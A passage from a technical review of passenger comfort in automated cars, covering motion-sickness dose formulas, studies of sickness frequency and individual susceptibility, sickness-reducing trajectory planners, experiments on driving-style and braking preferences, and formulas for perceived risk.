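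The formula is convenient for planning because the square of the dose is another sum of squared accelerations. An engineer can add $w_S\int a_w^2\,dt$ to the objective and choose a weight, as with the other terms. However, the filter needs a longer memory than the rest of the formula, since one cycle at 0.2 Hz takes five seconds and some planners look only two or three seconds ahead.

### Why a seasickness formula fits cars badly

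The standard came out of years of research that began in the Second World War, when seasickness threatened the performance of soldiers arriving by ship. It covers only vertical motion because large ships make people sick mainly by moving up and down. In a car, horizontal motion causes the sickness. Engineers often apply the standard's formula to horizontal motion too, which may be reasonable but goes beyond what the original research established.

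Vomiting is also a poor outcome to count in a car. Passengers on a ship may be stuck with the motion for hours, whereas car trips are shorter and a human driver can slow down or stop when someone complains. Most carsick people get a headache, cold sweat, dizziness or nausea and never reach the stage that the formula predicts. On the MISC scale, the formula is about reaching 10, while nausea starts at 6 and a passenger at 4 or 5 is already having a bad trip. (Even the MISC isn't quite a scale of misery. Bos and colleagues cite evidence that people find the first nausea slightly less unpleasant than the severe headache or dizziness that often comes before it.)

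The formula also cannot represent recovery. An integral of squares never decreases, so a passenger who feels fine again after twenty minutes parked at a charging station has the same dose as before the stop. The formula does not account for what the passenger can see, either.

These faults matter more as cars become automated. Bos and colleagues estimate that 60–70% of passengers get carsick at some point, more than the 46% quoted earlier. Only about 30% of the people in cars today are passengers, so roughly 20% of occupants are affected. If everyone becomes a passenger, the share rises to 60–70%. This assumes that current drivers are as susceptible as current passengers, but many drivers may have chosen to drive to avoid feeling ill.

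### Which frequencies make people sick

For a long time there was little evidence about very slow horizontal motion, because the machines needed to produce it must travel so far. A machine that swings someone back and forth at frequency $f$ with a peak acceleration $a$ needs a total travel of $2a/(2\pi f)^2$. With a peak of 2 m/s², that is about 10 centimetres at 1 Hz, 2.5 metres at 0.2 Hz and 28 metres at 0.06 Hz. An early study, Golding, Mueller and Gresty's *A motion sickness maximum around the 0.2 Hz frequency range* (2001), used a lower peak of 1 m/s² and only three frequencies (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 Hz). Its 12 participants were all highly susceptible to motion sickness.

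TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has a sled with about 30 metres of usable track. In *Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness*, Bos, Souman and colleagues (2024) used it to test forward-and-backward and sideways motion, and used a separate simulator for vertical motion. They kept the peak acceleration at 2 m/s² and varied the frequency from 0.06 to 3.2 Hz. The vertical experiment had 29 participants, the forward-and-backward one 45 and the sideways one 22, and 14 people took part in more than one. Each participant was meant to ride for 20 minutes on three separate days, at a different frequency each time, and give a MISC score every two minutes. The researchers stopped a ride if the score reached 7.

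Sickness peaked at 0.23 Hz, or one cycle every 4.3 seconds, compared with 0.17 Hz in the ISO standard. Above the peak, sensitivity fell more slowly than it does in the standard's filter, which matters more for driving than the small difference in the peak. A brisk lane change that takes two or three seconds has a frequency of 0.33 to 0.5 Hz, so a planner using the ISO filter would penalize it too little. Bos and colleagues say the standard leads to a "gross underestimation" of carsickness and should be revised.

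They also found that one filter was good enough for all three directions. Frequency and direction interacted, but the effect was much smaller than that of frequency itself or of the differences between people. This supports using the vertical formula's general approach for horizontal motion. The curves show only how sensitivity changes with frequency within each direction, so they don't establish that a sideways push is as sickening as the same push forwards. TNO planned to publish the conversion factors between directions separately.

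The evidence conflicts below 0.2 Hz. Donohew and Griffin (2004) found much more sickness at these frequencies than the standard or the TNO results would predict. They kept peak velocity constant, so their peak acceleration fell from 1.3 m/s² at 0.2 Hz to 0.2 m/s² at the lowest frequency. The TNO team argues that its accelerations are closer to those of driving. This is true of city traffic, but a long motorway bend combines low frequency with low acceleration. All the TNO motion was perfectly regular. In Kuiper's sled experiment, described earlier, regular motion made people less sick than motion they couldn't predict, so the shape of the TNO curve probably applies to traffic better than the levels of sickness do.

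### What the passenger sees and expects

Most researchers explain motion sickness as a conflict between the motion a person senses and the motion the brain expects from past experience and its own commands to the muscles. A passenger reading in the back does not expect a turn the way the driver steering the car does. A rival theory is that unstable posture causes motion sickness, and Bos, Diels and Souman consider the two theories largely compatible.

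One widely used version, the subjective vertical conflict model, attributes sickness to the difference between the vertical that the body senses and the vertical that the brain expects. The organs of balance respond to gravity and the car's acceleration together. When a car brakes at 2 m/s², the combined force points about 11.5 degrees away from true vertical, much as if the car had tipped forward, and the brain has to work out how much of that is tilt and how much is braking. The model calculates both verticals from the car's acceleration and rotation, and some forms of it also use the rotation that the passenger sees.

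What passengers look at can make a large difference to how sick they feel, even when the driving is the same. *Personalizing motion sickness models* (Kotian et al., 2025) uses data from an experiment in which 20 people rode around the same track while doing three tasks. The average final MISC score was about 4.5 with a listening task, 5 with a static visual task and 6.5 with a moving one. Nausea begins between the lowest and highest of these scores.

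Kotian's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Motion Perception and Sickness Modelling and Prediction for Automated Driving and Simulators*, compared several conflict models and found that some predicted perceived motion well and others predicted sickness well, but none did both. He then tested the best compromise on 32 people who experienced slow pitching, the rotation that tips a car's nose up or down. With its published settings, the model gave unrealistic estimates of how far people felt they had tipped, and it predicted the wrong direction of perceived motion when they saw the motion without feeling it. Adjusting the settings and adding thresholds for the organs of balance improved the match considerably. But if a model can predict nausea while getting the direction of perceived motion wrong, the conflict it calculates may not be the one that occurs in the passenger's brain. Engineers should be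 wary of using it for situations unlike those it was tuned on.

### Passengers who differ from the average

People vary so much in their susceptibility that the average can be misleading. Kotian and colleagues therefore split the prediction into two parts. The conflict model, which is the same for everyone, feeds an accumulation model that describes how symptoms build up and fade in a particular person. The accumulation model has a fast pathway, with a time constant of around a minute, that responds directly to the conflict. A slower pathway accounts for recovery and for hypersensitivity, in which someone who has recently been ill gets ill again faster. Both pathways leak, so unlike the ISO dose, the predicted sickness falls when the car stops, as real sickness does.

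The full accumulation model has five settings per person, but fitting just two of them to each person gave most of the reduction in error. These were the gain, which sets how strongly the person reacts, and the time constant of the fast pathway. On data from a slalom drive, the typical error was 1.94 MISC points with the same settings for everyone, 1.13 with two personal settings and 0.74 with all five.

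Some of that improvement is automatic, because a model with more adjustable settings will fit the same data more closely. Kotian and colleagues chose two settings over five partly to avoid overfitting. To test the model on new data, they simulated 1,000 passengers, with settings drawn from the range found in earlier experiments, and predicted the scores of 47 people in a different study. The model predicted the median score over time well, with an average error of 0.47 points, but understated how much people differed. This shows that the method can forecast how a population will react to a ride, but not that a car could forecast how sick a new passenger will get, which would require finding that person's settings first.

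The settings fell into three clusters, for people of high, medium and low susceptibility. The average of the 44 participants lay in a gap between the clusters, where there were no participants. Going by the thesis, a planner tuned for the average passenger would be systematically wrong for many of them.

Asking passengers about motion sickness in advance may not help much. In *Optimal Trajectory Planning for Mitigated Motion Sickness*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 people and found no significant correlation between their answers to a standard questionnaire about past motion sickness and how sick they became. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate correlation, but the result suggests that the car would have to learn from the ride itself, as Mo's controller tries to do by adjusting a passenger's sickness weight.

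### Planners that try to reduce sickness

The simplest way to make a ride less sickening is to drive more gently in general, and the plain acceleration term already encourages that. The case for a separate sickness term depends on how much it adds. Zheng, Shyrokau and Keviczky (2023), in *Mitigating Motion Sickness with Optimization-based Motion Planning*, tested this directly in simulation. Their planner minimises

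$$J = \int \left(a_{x,f}^2 + a_{y,f}^2\right)dt + W\,T,$$

where $a_{x,f}$ and $a_{y,f}$ are the longitudinal and lateral accelerations after a filter that keeps the sickening frequencies, $T$ is travel time and $W$ is its weight. They compared it with a planner that penalised acceleration at all frequencies equally. The filter reduced the sickening part of the acceleration by up to 11.3%, and the price was more acceleration overall. So sickness and momentary comfort do compete, and a planner with a single acceleration term can't serve both perfectly. But 11.3% was the best case. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier simulation study with a similar result, in which an objective based on predicted sickness did best but a plain acceleration cost came very close and needed far less computing.

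Zheng and colleagues also recorded people driving the public road on which they had based the simulation. The planner's squared dose was 32% lower than that of the best human driver, so the dose itself was about 18% lower. The planner only had to stay within the lane edges and speed limits, so this reduction is probably an upper limit for a real road with traffic.

Both these results were calculated from acceleration, whereas Jain's team put people in a moving simulator. The team's planner minimises a weighted sum of the sickness dose and travel time, and can leave the centre of the lane to cut corners. The team compared it with an aggressive simulated driver that followed the centre line and slowed down little for bends. All 16 participants took both drives, at least a week apart. They answered quiz questions on a tablet during the drives and could not see the road.

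| | Aggressive drive | Sickness-reducing drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 16.7 km | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Speed range | 5 to 22 m/s | 3 to 10 m/s |
| Planned dose (MSDV) | 72.7 | 34 |
| Stopped early because of nausea | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The average MISC score at the end was 65% lower with the sickness-reducing planner, and every participant felt less sick. The real difference may have been larger, since Jain and colleagues scored people who dropped out as if they had stayed at 6, although they would probably have got worse.

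The trip also took 50% longer, at an average of 22 km/h, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the planning rather than the lower speed. If the aggressive driver had followed the same path at two-thirds of the speed, that trip would also have taken 45 minutes. Every acceleration would have fallen to four-ninths of its value, and the dose would have fallen by about 46%, ignoring the change in frequency, compared with 53% for the planner. A fair test would give both drives the same travel time.

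Letting the car cut corners is the more promising part of the result because it did not lengthen the trip. When the planner could move 1 metre from the centre of the lane instead of 0.5, the calculated dose fell by 19% and the trip became 4% shorter. Raising the limit to 2 metres brought a much smaller improvement. However, a car 1.8 metres wide has only about 0.9 metres to spare on each side of a 3.6-metre lane, and the simulated road had no other traffic. Driving close to the lane edge may also make passengers feel less safe, even if they feel better in the bends.

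Jain's planner has a subtler problem because it uses the dose as a running total. The dose is a square root, so the same hard stop adds less to it late in a ride than near the beginning, yet people tend to become more sensitive once they have started to feel ill. Zheng's planner minimises the squared dose, so the same stop at least adds the same amount whenever it happens.

No experiment so far has measured how many minutes a passenger would give up to avoid nausea. Zheng and colleagues suggest letting passengers adjust $W$ during the trip, and *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction* (2020) proposes much the same. The TNO researchers would also let passengers choose the route, so that they could take a longer road with fewer bends. All these proposals face a problem raised in the robotaxi interviews, that people may not want to fill in a form before every ride.

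### Announcing the next manoeuvre

If sickness comes partly from unexpected motion, a car could reduce it by warning passengers, without changing its trajectory. Automated cars are well suited to this because they plan their movements in advance.

Reuten, Yunus and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road*, tested whether warning passengers of a car's movements reduces car sickness. On a test track in Sweden, 14 Volvo employees sat in the back of a car with the view blocked while a trained driver accelerated, braked and changed lanes in an order they couldn't predict. Each person did three sessions. One had no warnings. In another, a recorded voice said "fast", "slow", "left" or "right" about a second before each manoeuvre. In the third, motors in the seat cushion vibrated under the part of the legs that corresponded to the coming motion.

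The vibration reduced symptoms by about 40%, a significant effect. The voice reduced them by about 18%, which was not significant with so few people. The researchers found no systematic difference between the sessions in the component of the car's acceleration that causes sickness, so the ISO formula would have predicted the same sickness in all three.

Earlier results are mixed. Reuten and colleagues list two studies in which cues that passengers could feel significantly reduced sickness and four in which they didn't, including two of their own. One of the successful studies, by Li and Chen, used a vibrating cushion with 20 people, according to Aledhari and colleagues. When Reuten's team pooled its laboratory experiments, the cues reduced sickness overall, but only by about 11%. The sled in those experiments moved only forwards and backwards, so people had less to learn from a cue. This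 could explain why vibration worked better in a car, where the next move could be in any of four directions, but with a sample of 14, the better result could also be due to chance.

Participants also knew when they were getting cues and rated their own symptoms, so some of the benefit could come from expecting to feel better. The weaker effect of the voice is only slight evidence against this, because most people preferred the vibration and may have expected more from it. The windows were also covered, which made the cues the only warning available, so passengers who can glance at the road would probably benefit less.

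Cues won't work if the planner keeps changing its plan. If the seat signals a lane change and the car then stays in its lane, the cue creates a false expectation. A planner that supports cues would need a penalty for departing from a manoeuvre it has already signalled, similar to the extended-comfort check in NAVSIM but measured against the cues the passenger has received.

### How far simulator results carry over to the road

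*Does the Testing Environment Matter?* (Papaioannou and Shyrokau, 2026) compared the same drive on a public road, on a test track and in a moving simulator at Delft. The track version came from *Efficient Motion Sickness Assessment*, in which Harmankaya, Brietzke and colleagues developed a way to calculate a path and speed that recreate a road drive in a small area. In all three settings, people regularly reported their MISC score while doing a task that kept their eyes off the road.

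The average peak sickness score was 2.74 on the road and 2.34 on the track, but only 1.07 in the simulator. The simulator's platform can travel just 67 centimetres, so it can't reproduce strong motion below 0.5 Hz, the range that matters most for sickness. Scores in the three groups were similar for the first 13 minutes and then diverged. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, the differences at individual minutes were significant only around minutes 15 and 16, but the groups clearly differed overall in how fast sickness grew.

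The same 47 people, with an average age of 28, did the road and track drives, while a different group of 28 people, with an average age of 22, used the simulator. The two groups reported similar susceptibility to motion sickness. An experiment by Talsma and colleagues, which Kotian's team also used, avoids comparing different groups because the same 24 people rode in both a car and a simulator. Their average final scores were about 5.5 in the car and 1.5 in the simulator, so the gap isn't only due to differences between participants.

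The ISO dose was nine to ten times lower in the simulator than on the road, but the sickness score was only 61% lower. If the two were proportional, the simulator score would have been about 0.3. Symptoms may not rise in proportion to motion. The accumulation model raises its output to the power 0.4, which turns a tenfold drop into a drop of about 60%, though this ignores how the model's two pathways interact. Something besides the measured motion, such as staring at a tablet in a closed cabin, may also have made people uncomfortable. In either case, a planner that halves the dose should not be expected to halve the sickness.

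This matters for Jain's result, which came from the same simulator. The team had tuned the platform to be as sickening as possible, and for the sickness-reducing drive it delivered about half the planned dose, far more than in the 2026 comparison. But it reproduced motion faithfully only above about 0.2 Hz. Driving a winding road more slowly lowers the frequency of the sway, so at two-thirds of the speed, a 0.27 Hz sway becomes a 0.18 Hz sway. The simulator would have weakened the second more than the first, even though both are close to the most sickening frequency. Some of the 65% reduction may therefore have come from the simulator itself. Harmankaya's compact track would be a better place to repeat the experiment, since a real car can fully produce low-frequency motion.

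## Driving-style experiments in simulators and on test tracks

Hardly anyone wants to feel sick, so engineers can assume that less nausea is better. The right speeds, gaps and lane positions are harder to judge, because drivers have different habits and presumably different tastes. An engineer might base the car's driving style on each passenger's own, but that would work only if people want to be driven the way they drive, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

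### Arguments for a familiar style and for a cautious one

Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, base the argument for matching a car's driving style to its driver's on Summala's model of how drivers stay comfortable. In this model, drivers keep a margin from obstacles and road edges, limit how hard they brake and accelerate, follow written and unwritten rules, and try to make progress. For example, when a light turns yellow, they tend to carry on if stopping would require braking harder than 3 to 3.5 m/s². People set these limits differently, so a car that copied someone's driving should stay within that person's limits. Matching might also help in cars that sometimes hand back control, because the driver would take over in conditions they can manage.

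*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) cites a simulator experiment by Ma and Zhang that suggests people trust an automated car more when its style resembles their own. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* reports that riders who scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability felt least safe when the car scored lower on those traits. But the researchers conclude that cars should have all three traits, which supports a considerate default at least as much as it supports matching the car's style to the rider's.

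The argument for a cautious default starts from the passenger's lack of control. In Horswill and McKenna's study, described earlier, participants chose lower speeds when they imagined being passengers. The same driving may also feel sportier to a passenger than to the driver. Vasile and colleagues' 42 participants rated their own driving 2.62 on average, on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), and thought a front-seat passenger would rate it 2.90. If they are right about their passengers, a car that copied their driving exactly would feel sportier than they intend.

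### Secret replays of people's own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested style matching by having a simulated car drive people in their own style without telling them. Fifteen students first drove a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, they rode through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, another participant's, a defensive one and an aggressive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving. They scored every style for defensiveness, using features such as following distance and speed in turns.

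On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. The difference was significant in two of the four tasks: changing lanes with a fast car approaching and turning left at traffic lights. In another lane-changing task, participants on average chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

Most participants nevertheless thought they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% had failed to identify their own. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One participant, after riding in a replay of their own driving, said that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

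The 0.86 may be too high. Participants rated how much they liked a ride and how much it resembled their own driving in the same interview, and people who enjoy a ride may tend to think they drive that way. The significance tests also treated about 60 ratings as independent, although they came from only 15 people.

Because the simulator did not move, the preference for defensive driving must have come from what people saw, such as gaps and speeds, rather than from forces on the body. An objective that represented passengers only by acceleration and jerk would therefore miss it.

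Haselberger and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a moving simulator, concentrating on the car's position in its lane. Of 42 people who started, ten dropped out because of motion sickness. The other 32 rode along five kilometres of rural road, with more than 30 bends and four oncoming trucks, in clear weather and in rain. They too experienced four styles:

- The passive style cut corners slightly and moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming trucks.
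- The "rail" style aimed for the centre of the lane.
- The sporty style cut corners much more and barely reacted to trucks.
- The replay repeated the participant's own steering from an earlier drive, in which the software had controlled the speed.

The passive style averaged 8.40 out of 10 for comfort, the rail style 7.92, the replay 7.06 and the sporty style 5.80. Only 18% of participants clearly recognised their own replay. Half had never driven a simulator before, so some replays may have captured clumsy steering more than an established style. Besides its different lane position, the passive style had lower acceleration limits and took bends more slowly.

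Oncoming trucks made people significantly less relaxed in every driving style except the passive one. Only 15% of participants said they had clearly noticed differences in how the car reacted to traffic. Most passengers probably could not have asked for this adjustment, but they seem to have benefited from it.

### Natural driving is not always comfortable

Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, separated comfort from familiarity more carefully. They took 24 people along a simulated British road in the University of Leeds' moving simulator. Two of the three driving styles, Defensive and Aggressive, were recordings of real drivers. The third, called Turner, came from a neural network trained on ten people's driving. Participants rated each style from −5 to +5 at 24 points along the route and again at the end. They rated comfort and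 naturalness on separate days, about a week apart. The researchers defined natural driving as the style "closest to your own driving".

Participants found the Defensive style the most comfortable. During the drives, the odds of a high comfort rating were about four times as great for Defensive as for Aggressive, and seven times as great as for Turner. Participants also found Defensive the most natural, followed by Aggressive and then Turner.

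The researchers then divided the participants by sensation seeking, a personality trait that goes with faster and riskier driving. The 11 with the higher scores found the Aggressive style about as natural as the Defensive one but less comfortable. They apparently saw some of their own driving in the Aggressive style but did not want to be driven that way. In Basu's experiment, by contrast, people's preferences nearly matched what they thought their own style was. Peng and colleagues asked the two questions a week apart, which makes liking a ride less likely to influence whether it seems familiar. However, the Leeds experiment did not compare the styles with measurements of each participant's own driving.

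Turner's low scores are weak evidence against machine-like driving in general, because a smoother machine might have scored higher. The researchers trained Turner on little data and tuned its controls by hand, and its speed fluctuated more than the defensive driver's.

### Choosing a speed or a setting

Riders in these experiments could only choose among the styles on offer, but Delmas and colleagues let people name any speed in an online study. In the study, 103 French speakers read short descriptions of a character in an automated car on a motorway, a secondary road or a city street, in clear weather or heavy rain, with light or heavy traffic. For each situation, they gave the speed they would want the car to drive and the speed they would drive themselves. The researchers told them to ignore speeding fines.

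| Road and weather | Own speed (km/h) | Preferred automated speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 128.5 | 125.2 |
| Motorway, heavy rain | 107.2 | 103.5 |
| Secondary road, clear | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Secondary road, heavy rain | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| City, clear | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| City, heavy rain | 43.7 | 40.7 |

People wanted the automated car to drive about 3 km/h slower than they would drive themselves, whatever the road and weather. Rain had a much larger effect, lowering both their own motorway speed and the speed they wanted from the car by more than 20 km/h.

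The gap also depended on trust. Delmas and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\text{preferred automated speed} - \text{own speed} = -9.83 + 2.01 \times \text{trust},$$

with trust in automated cars on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone with the lowest trust would want the car to go about 8 km/h slower than they drive, and someone with the highest trust would want almost exactly their own speed. But trust explained only about 15% of the variation. Reading about a wet motorway is also very different from riding on one, and the participants' own speeds were what they said they would do. Basu's results suggest caution about such self-descriptions.

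In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen people drove along a simulated motorway, then rode in an automated car and adjusted its style on a touchscreen until they were happy with it. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps.

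Participants could use the screen to adjust settings such as overtaking, following distance and acceleration, but the paper lists no setting for lane position, so the software probably kept the car centred by default rather than by their choice.

Shah and colleagues also report that preferences were often "inversely related" to manual driving. This could mean that the most aggressive drivers wanted the gentlest cars, or that drivers in general wanted the car to be more cautious than they were. If almost everyone drove faster than the overall average and chose an automated speed below it, the two sets of measurements would appear inversely related even if the fastest drivers still chose the fastest automated cars.

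### A motorway test that favoured matching

Vasile and colleagues got a different result on a public road. They analysed data from 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver-assistance systems. Each person drove an S-Class along a German motorway, then rode the same 71 km route in the passenger seat of another S-Class. The researchers presented this second car as automated. Its assistance systems drove about three-quarters of the time, and a safety driver drove the rest. The car strictly obeyed speed limits, never exceeded 130 km/h and kept a gap of one to two seconds.

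The researchers scored driving styles from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), based on top speed, typical gap, time spent less than a second behind another car and time spent speeding. The car averaged 0.18. Twenty-three participants had styles close enough to the car's to count as a match, and the other 19 drove more aggressively than the car. On a scale from −3 to +3, comfort ratings averaged 2.26 in the matched group and 1.83 in the other group. Safety ratings showed no relation to how well the styles matched.

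Nobody in the study drove much more defensively than the car, so everyone in the matched group was a fairly defensive driver. They may have liked the ride because it resembled their own driving, because it was gentle, or because careful people give higher ratings. Each participant rode in only one style, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The correlation between the ratings and the difference in style was also weak, at 0.09.

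Participants had also shown the researchers how they would like an automated car to drive by driving the second half of the route that way themselves. Their average score was 0.36, compared with 0.38 for their normal driving, which was not a significant difference. This is weaker evidence for matching than it appears, because the participants were still driving. If a driving style feels calmer to the driver than to a passenger, drivers can't easily tell how it would feel from the passenger seat.

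Some complaints had little to do with acceleration. The sixteen people who did not include the car's style among those they would choose rated its lane choice at −1.21 for comfort, compared with 0.21 among those who included it. A planner often chooses a lane before it computes the exact trajectory, so changing the weights on acceleration and jerk would not necessarily address these complaints.

### Whether method, context or age explains the clash

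| Study | What counted as a person's own style | What it competed with | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Secret replay | Defensive, aggressive and another person's style | More defensive overall |
| Haselberger and colleagues | Secret replay of steering | Passive, centred and sporty styles | Passive |
| Delmas and colleagues | Speed people said they would drive | Any speed | About 3 km/h slower |
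| Shah and colleagues | Measured driving | Adjustable settings | More cautious |
| Vasile and colleagues | Measured driving | Nothing; everyone had the same defensive ride | Slightly more comfort when styles matched |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The clearest support in the table for matching comes from the one experiment in which participants could not compare two automated styles. The results also depend on what a person's own style is compared with. Delmas and colleagues describe a motorway experiment by Griesche and colleagues in which people preferred their own style to artificial alternatives. The Leeds participants likewise preferred recordings of human drivers to awkward machine driving. Neither result shows that people would prefer their own style to a gentle, well-made one.

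The timing of ratings had a smaller effect. In Leeds, people rated the Aggressive style slightly more comfortable than Turner during the drive, but not at the end. They rated the Defensive style most comfortable both times.

Preferences probably also depend on context. In Griesche's experiment, participants more strongly preferred overtaking in their own style when another car was approaching in the left lane at 160 km/h than when the lane was empty. Basu's participants wanted extra caution in some tasks but not in others. So the same person may want a familiar style in one situation and a more defensive one in another.

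The evidence on age is harder to interpret. Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) let people experience replays of their own driving and of other styles. According to Peng and colleagues, drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred their own style, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style. Delmas and colleagues describe the older group's driving as affected by age. If people slow down because they see or react less well, their driving reflects their abilities as well as their taste, and an automated car doesn't share those limitations.

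Other studies that Vasile and colleagues review found different results. In an earlier experiment by Hartwich's team, both age groups preferred a younger driver's style. In another study, younger drivers preferred a defensive style and disliked their own style most. In a third, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one. Age may affect which style passengers prefer, but these results don't support a simple rule such as driving faster for older passengers.

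### How hard the car should brake

Two test-track experiments with real automated cars give engineers numbers for braking. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) recorded a professional chauffeur, who released the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then pressed the brake. They then built two versions of this two-step pattern and compared them with a conventional one-step profile.

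| Profile | Braking rate (m/s²) | Jerk as braking builds up (m/s³) | Squared-jerk term for the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Two-Step V1 | 0.5, then 1.0 | 1.0, then 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Two-Step V2 | 0.5, then 1.5 | 1.0, then 0.6 | 1.10 |

(The last column is calculated from the profiles, assuming constant jerk within each step.)

Thirty-six people rode in an automated Volkswagen Golf as it slowed for two bends, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign. They rode with each of three driving profiles twice, once watching the road and once playing a game on a phone. All three profiles averaged above 6 out of 7 for comfort in every situation, with no significant differences between them. Because almost everyone gave ratings near the top of the scale, the ratings couldn't distinguish the profiles well.

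In the rankings, participants put Two-Step V1 first significantly more often than Two-Step V2, but not significantly more often than One-Step. Horn and colleagues recommend V1, partly because nobody described it as physically uncomfortable or unsafe. The squared-jerk term also ranks V2 last and hardly separates the other two, so it is a reasonable proxy for preference among these profiles. Peak jerk is less useful because it is the same for the most and least popular profiles.

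At the stop sign, however, participants seemed to prefer One-Step, and some explained that they wanted to stop quickly and move on because the junction was empty. Horn and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Scherer and colleagues, in which people found gentle braking at up to 0.81 m/s² less pleasant than braking at up to 1.35 m/s² and thought the gentle braking started too early.

The phone game made no significant difference to comfort. Half of the 34 participants in the analysis said the game distracted them so much that they barely noticed the car's movements. These results may not hold for passengers who read for an hour, since each lap lasted only about five minutes.

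In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) drove 41 people in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² for crosswalks and blind intersections. At the crosswalks they varied how long the approaching pedestrian was visible, and at the intersections another vehicle was sometimes approaching. People generally preferred the two lower rates, but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian appeared more unexpectedly. At the intersections, the braking rate affected comfort more than the other vehicle's presence did. Carlowitz and colleagues recommend adapting the braking rate to the traffic situation.

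The hardest braking in Horn's experiment therefore matched the gentlest in Carlowitz's. People may judge a braking rate partly by comparing it with others they have just felt. If so, neither experiment shows which rate is comfortable in absolute terms. The situations also differed, and a passenger who can see a pedestrian knows why the car is braking. Being unable to see a reason for the motion may also explain why people rated similar accelerations more harshly in the Delft motion-platform tests, where they had no view of a road.

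The recommendations imply very different comfort weights. In the earlier stopping example, the best braking rate was $1/\sqrt{2w}$, so a rate of 1.0 m/s² requires a comfort weight of 0.5, while 2.5 m/s² requires only 0.08. The car must also start braking much earlier at the gentler rate, since stopping from 40 km/h takes about 62 metres at 1.0 m/s² and 25 metres at 2.5 m/s².

### What one fixed set of weights can do

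A planner that uses the same weights for every passenger should probably lean towards defensive driving. In the motorway test, people who drove more aggressively than the car still gave it an average rating of 1.83 out of a maximum of 3. Haselberger's sporty style scored 2.6 points lower out of 10 than the passive one. These results suggest that defensive driving would bother aggressive drivers less than sporty driving would bother most passengers.

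A car with fixed weights can still brake at different rates. Suppose the weights favour braking at 1.5 m/s² and a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The planner has to brake at about 3.5 m/s² to stop in time, and a hard constraint against hitting anyone will make it do so whatever the comfort weight. Carlowitz's participants accepted roughly this exception, so it doesn't require a separate set of weights.

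Other effects of context may point to attributes missing from the objective. A collision term that accounts for longer stopping distances on wet roads would slow the car in the rain. A penalty for passing close to oncoming trucks would move the car away from them without changing any other weight. If engineers instead varied the comfort weight with the weather, they might get a similar speed, but they could also needlessly change how the car brakes and steers.

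Some differences between people would remain even with a better list of attributes. At the same speed on the same road, a passenger who distrusts automated cars may want to go slower than one who doesn't. Trust can also change, and it rose slightly after a single ride in the motorway test. Weights tuned on nervous first-time riders might therefore produce driving that the same people find too cautious a year later. An algorithm that learned only from each passenger's own driving would not solve this, and would probably choose a style too aggressive for many of them.

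These experiments probably also overstate how much caution people want, because the participants had no appointment to keep and a slightly longer ride barely inconvenienced them. Some of the robotaxi users in China, by contrast, complained that their cars were too slow and hesitant.

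## Measuring perceived safety during a ride

Most of the driving-style experiments asked people to rate a whole ride or manoeuvre, but feeling unsafe often lasts only a few seconds, for example between the moment a passenger would have braked and the moment the car does. To penalise those seconds, a planner needs a formula that predicts them, and engineers need a way to record when passengers feel unsafe so they can check the formula.

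### Why a safe manoeuvre can feel dangerous

Passengers judge risk without knowing the car's plan. When a car approaches a queue, its software may already have planned to stop well short of it, but the passenger sees only that the car hasn't slowed down. As Elsner observed, passengers judge small gaps by human standards rather than by the software's reaction time. In a close pass, the other driver could still swerve even if the two paths don't cross.

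These fears are not simply mistakes. A late brake really does leave less margin if the road turns out to be slippery. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, compare several formulas for how risky a situation feels. For a stationary object, one of them is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} M v^2\, e^{-r/D},$$

where $M$ is the car's mass, $v$ its speed and $r$ its distance from the object. The first part is the energy of a crash. The exponential stands for how likely a crash seems, and $D$, which differs between drivers, sets how quickly that fades with distance. (The full version stops the exponential from falling below 0.001.)

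Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s stops 5 metres behind a stationary car, braking either early and gently or late and hard. The last row uses assumed values of 1,500 kg for mass and 10 metres for $D$.

| | Early stop | Late stop |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rate (m/s²) | 1.5 | 5 |
| Distance from the other car when braking starts (m) | 80 | 27.5 |
| Smallest gap (m) | 5 | 5 |
| Shortest time to collision (s) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
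| Peak perceived risk (kJ) | 5.0 | 16.7 |

The peak perceived risk of the late stop is 3.3 times that of the early stop for any $D$ up to 22.5 metres. The late stop saves 3.5 seconds, which is also how long a passenger who expects the early stop waits for the braking to begin.

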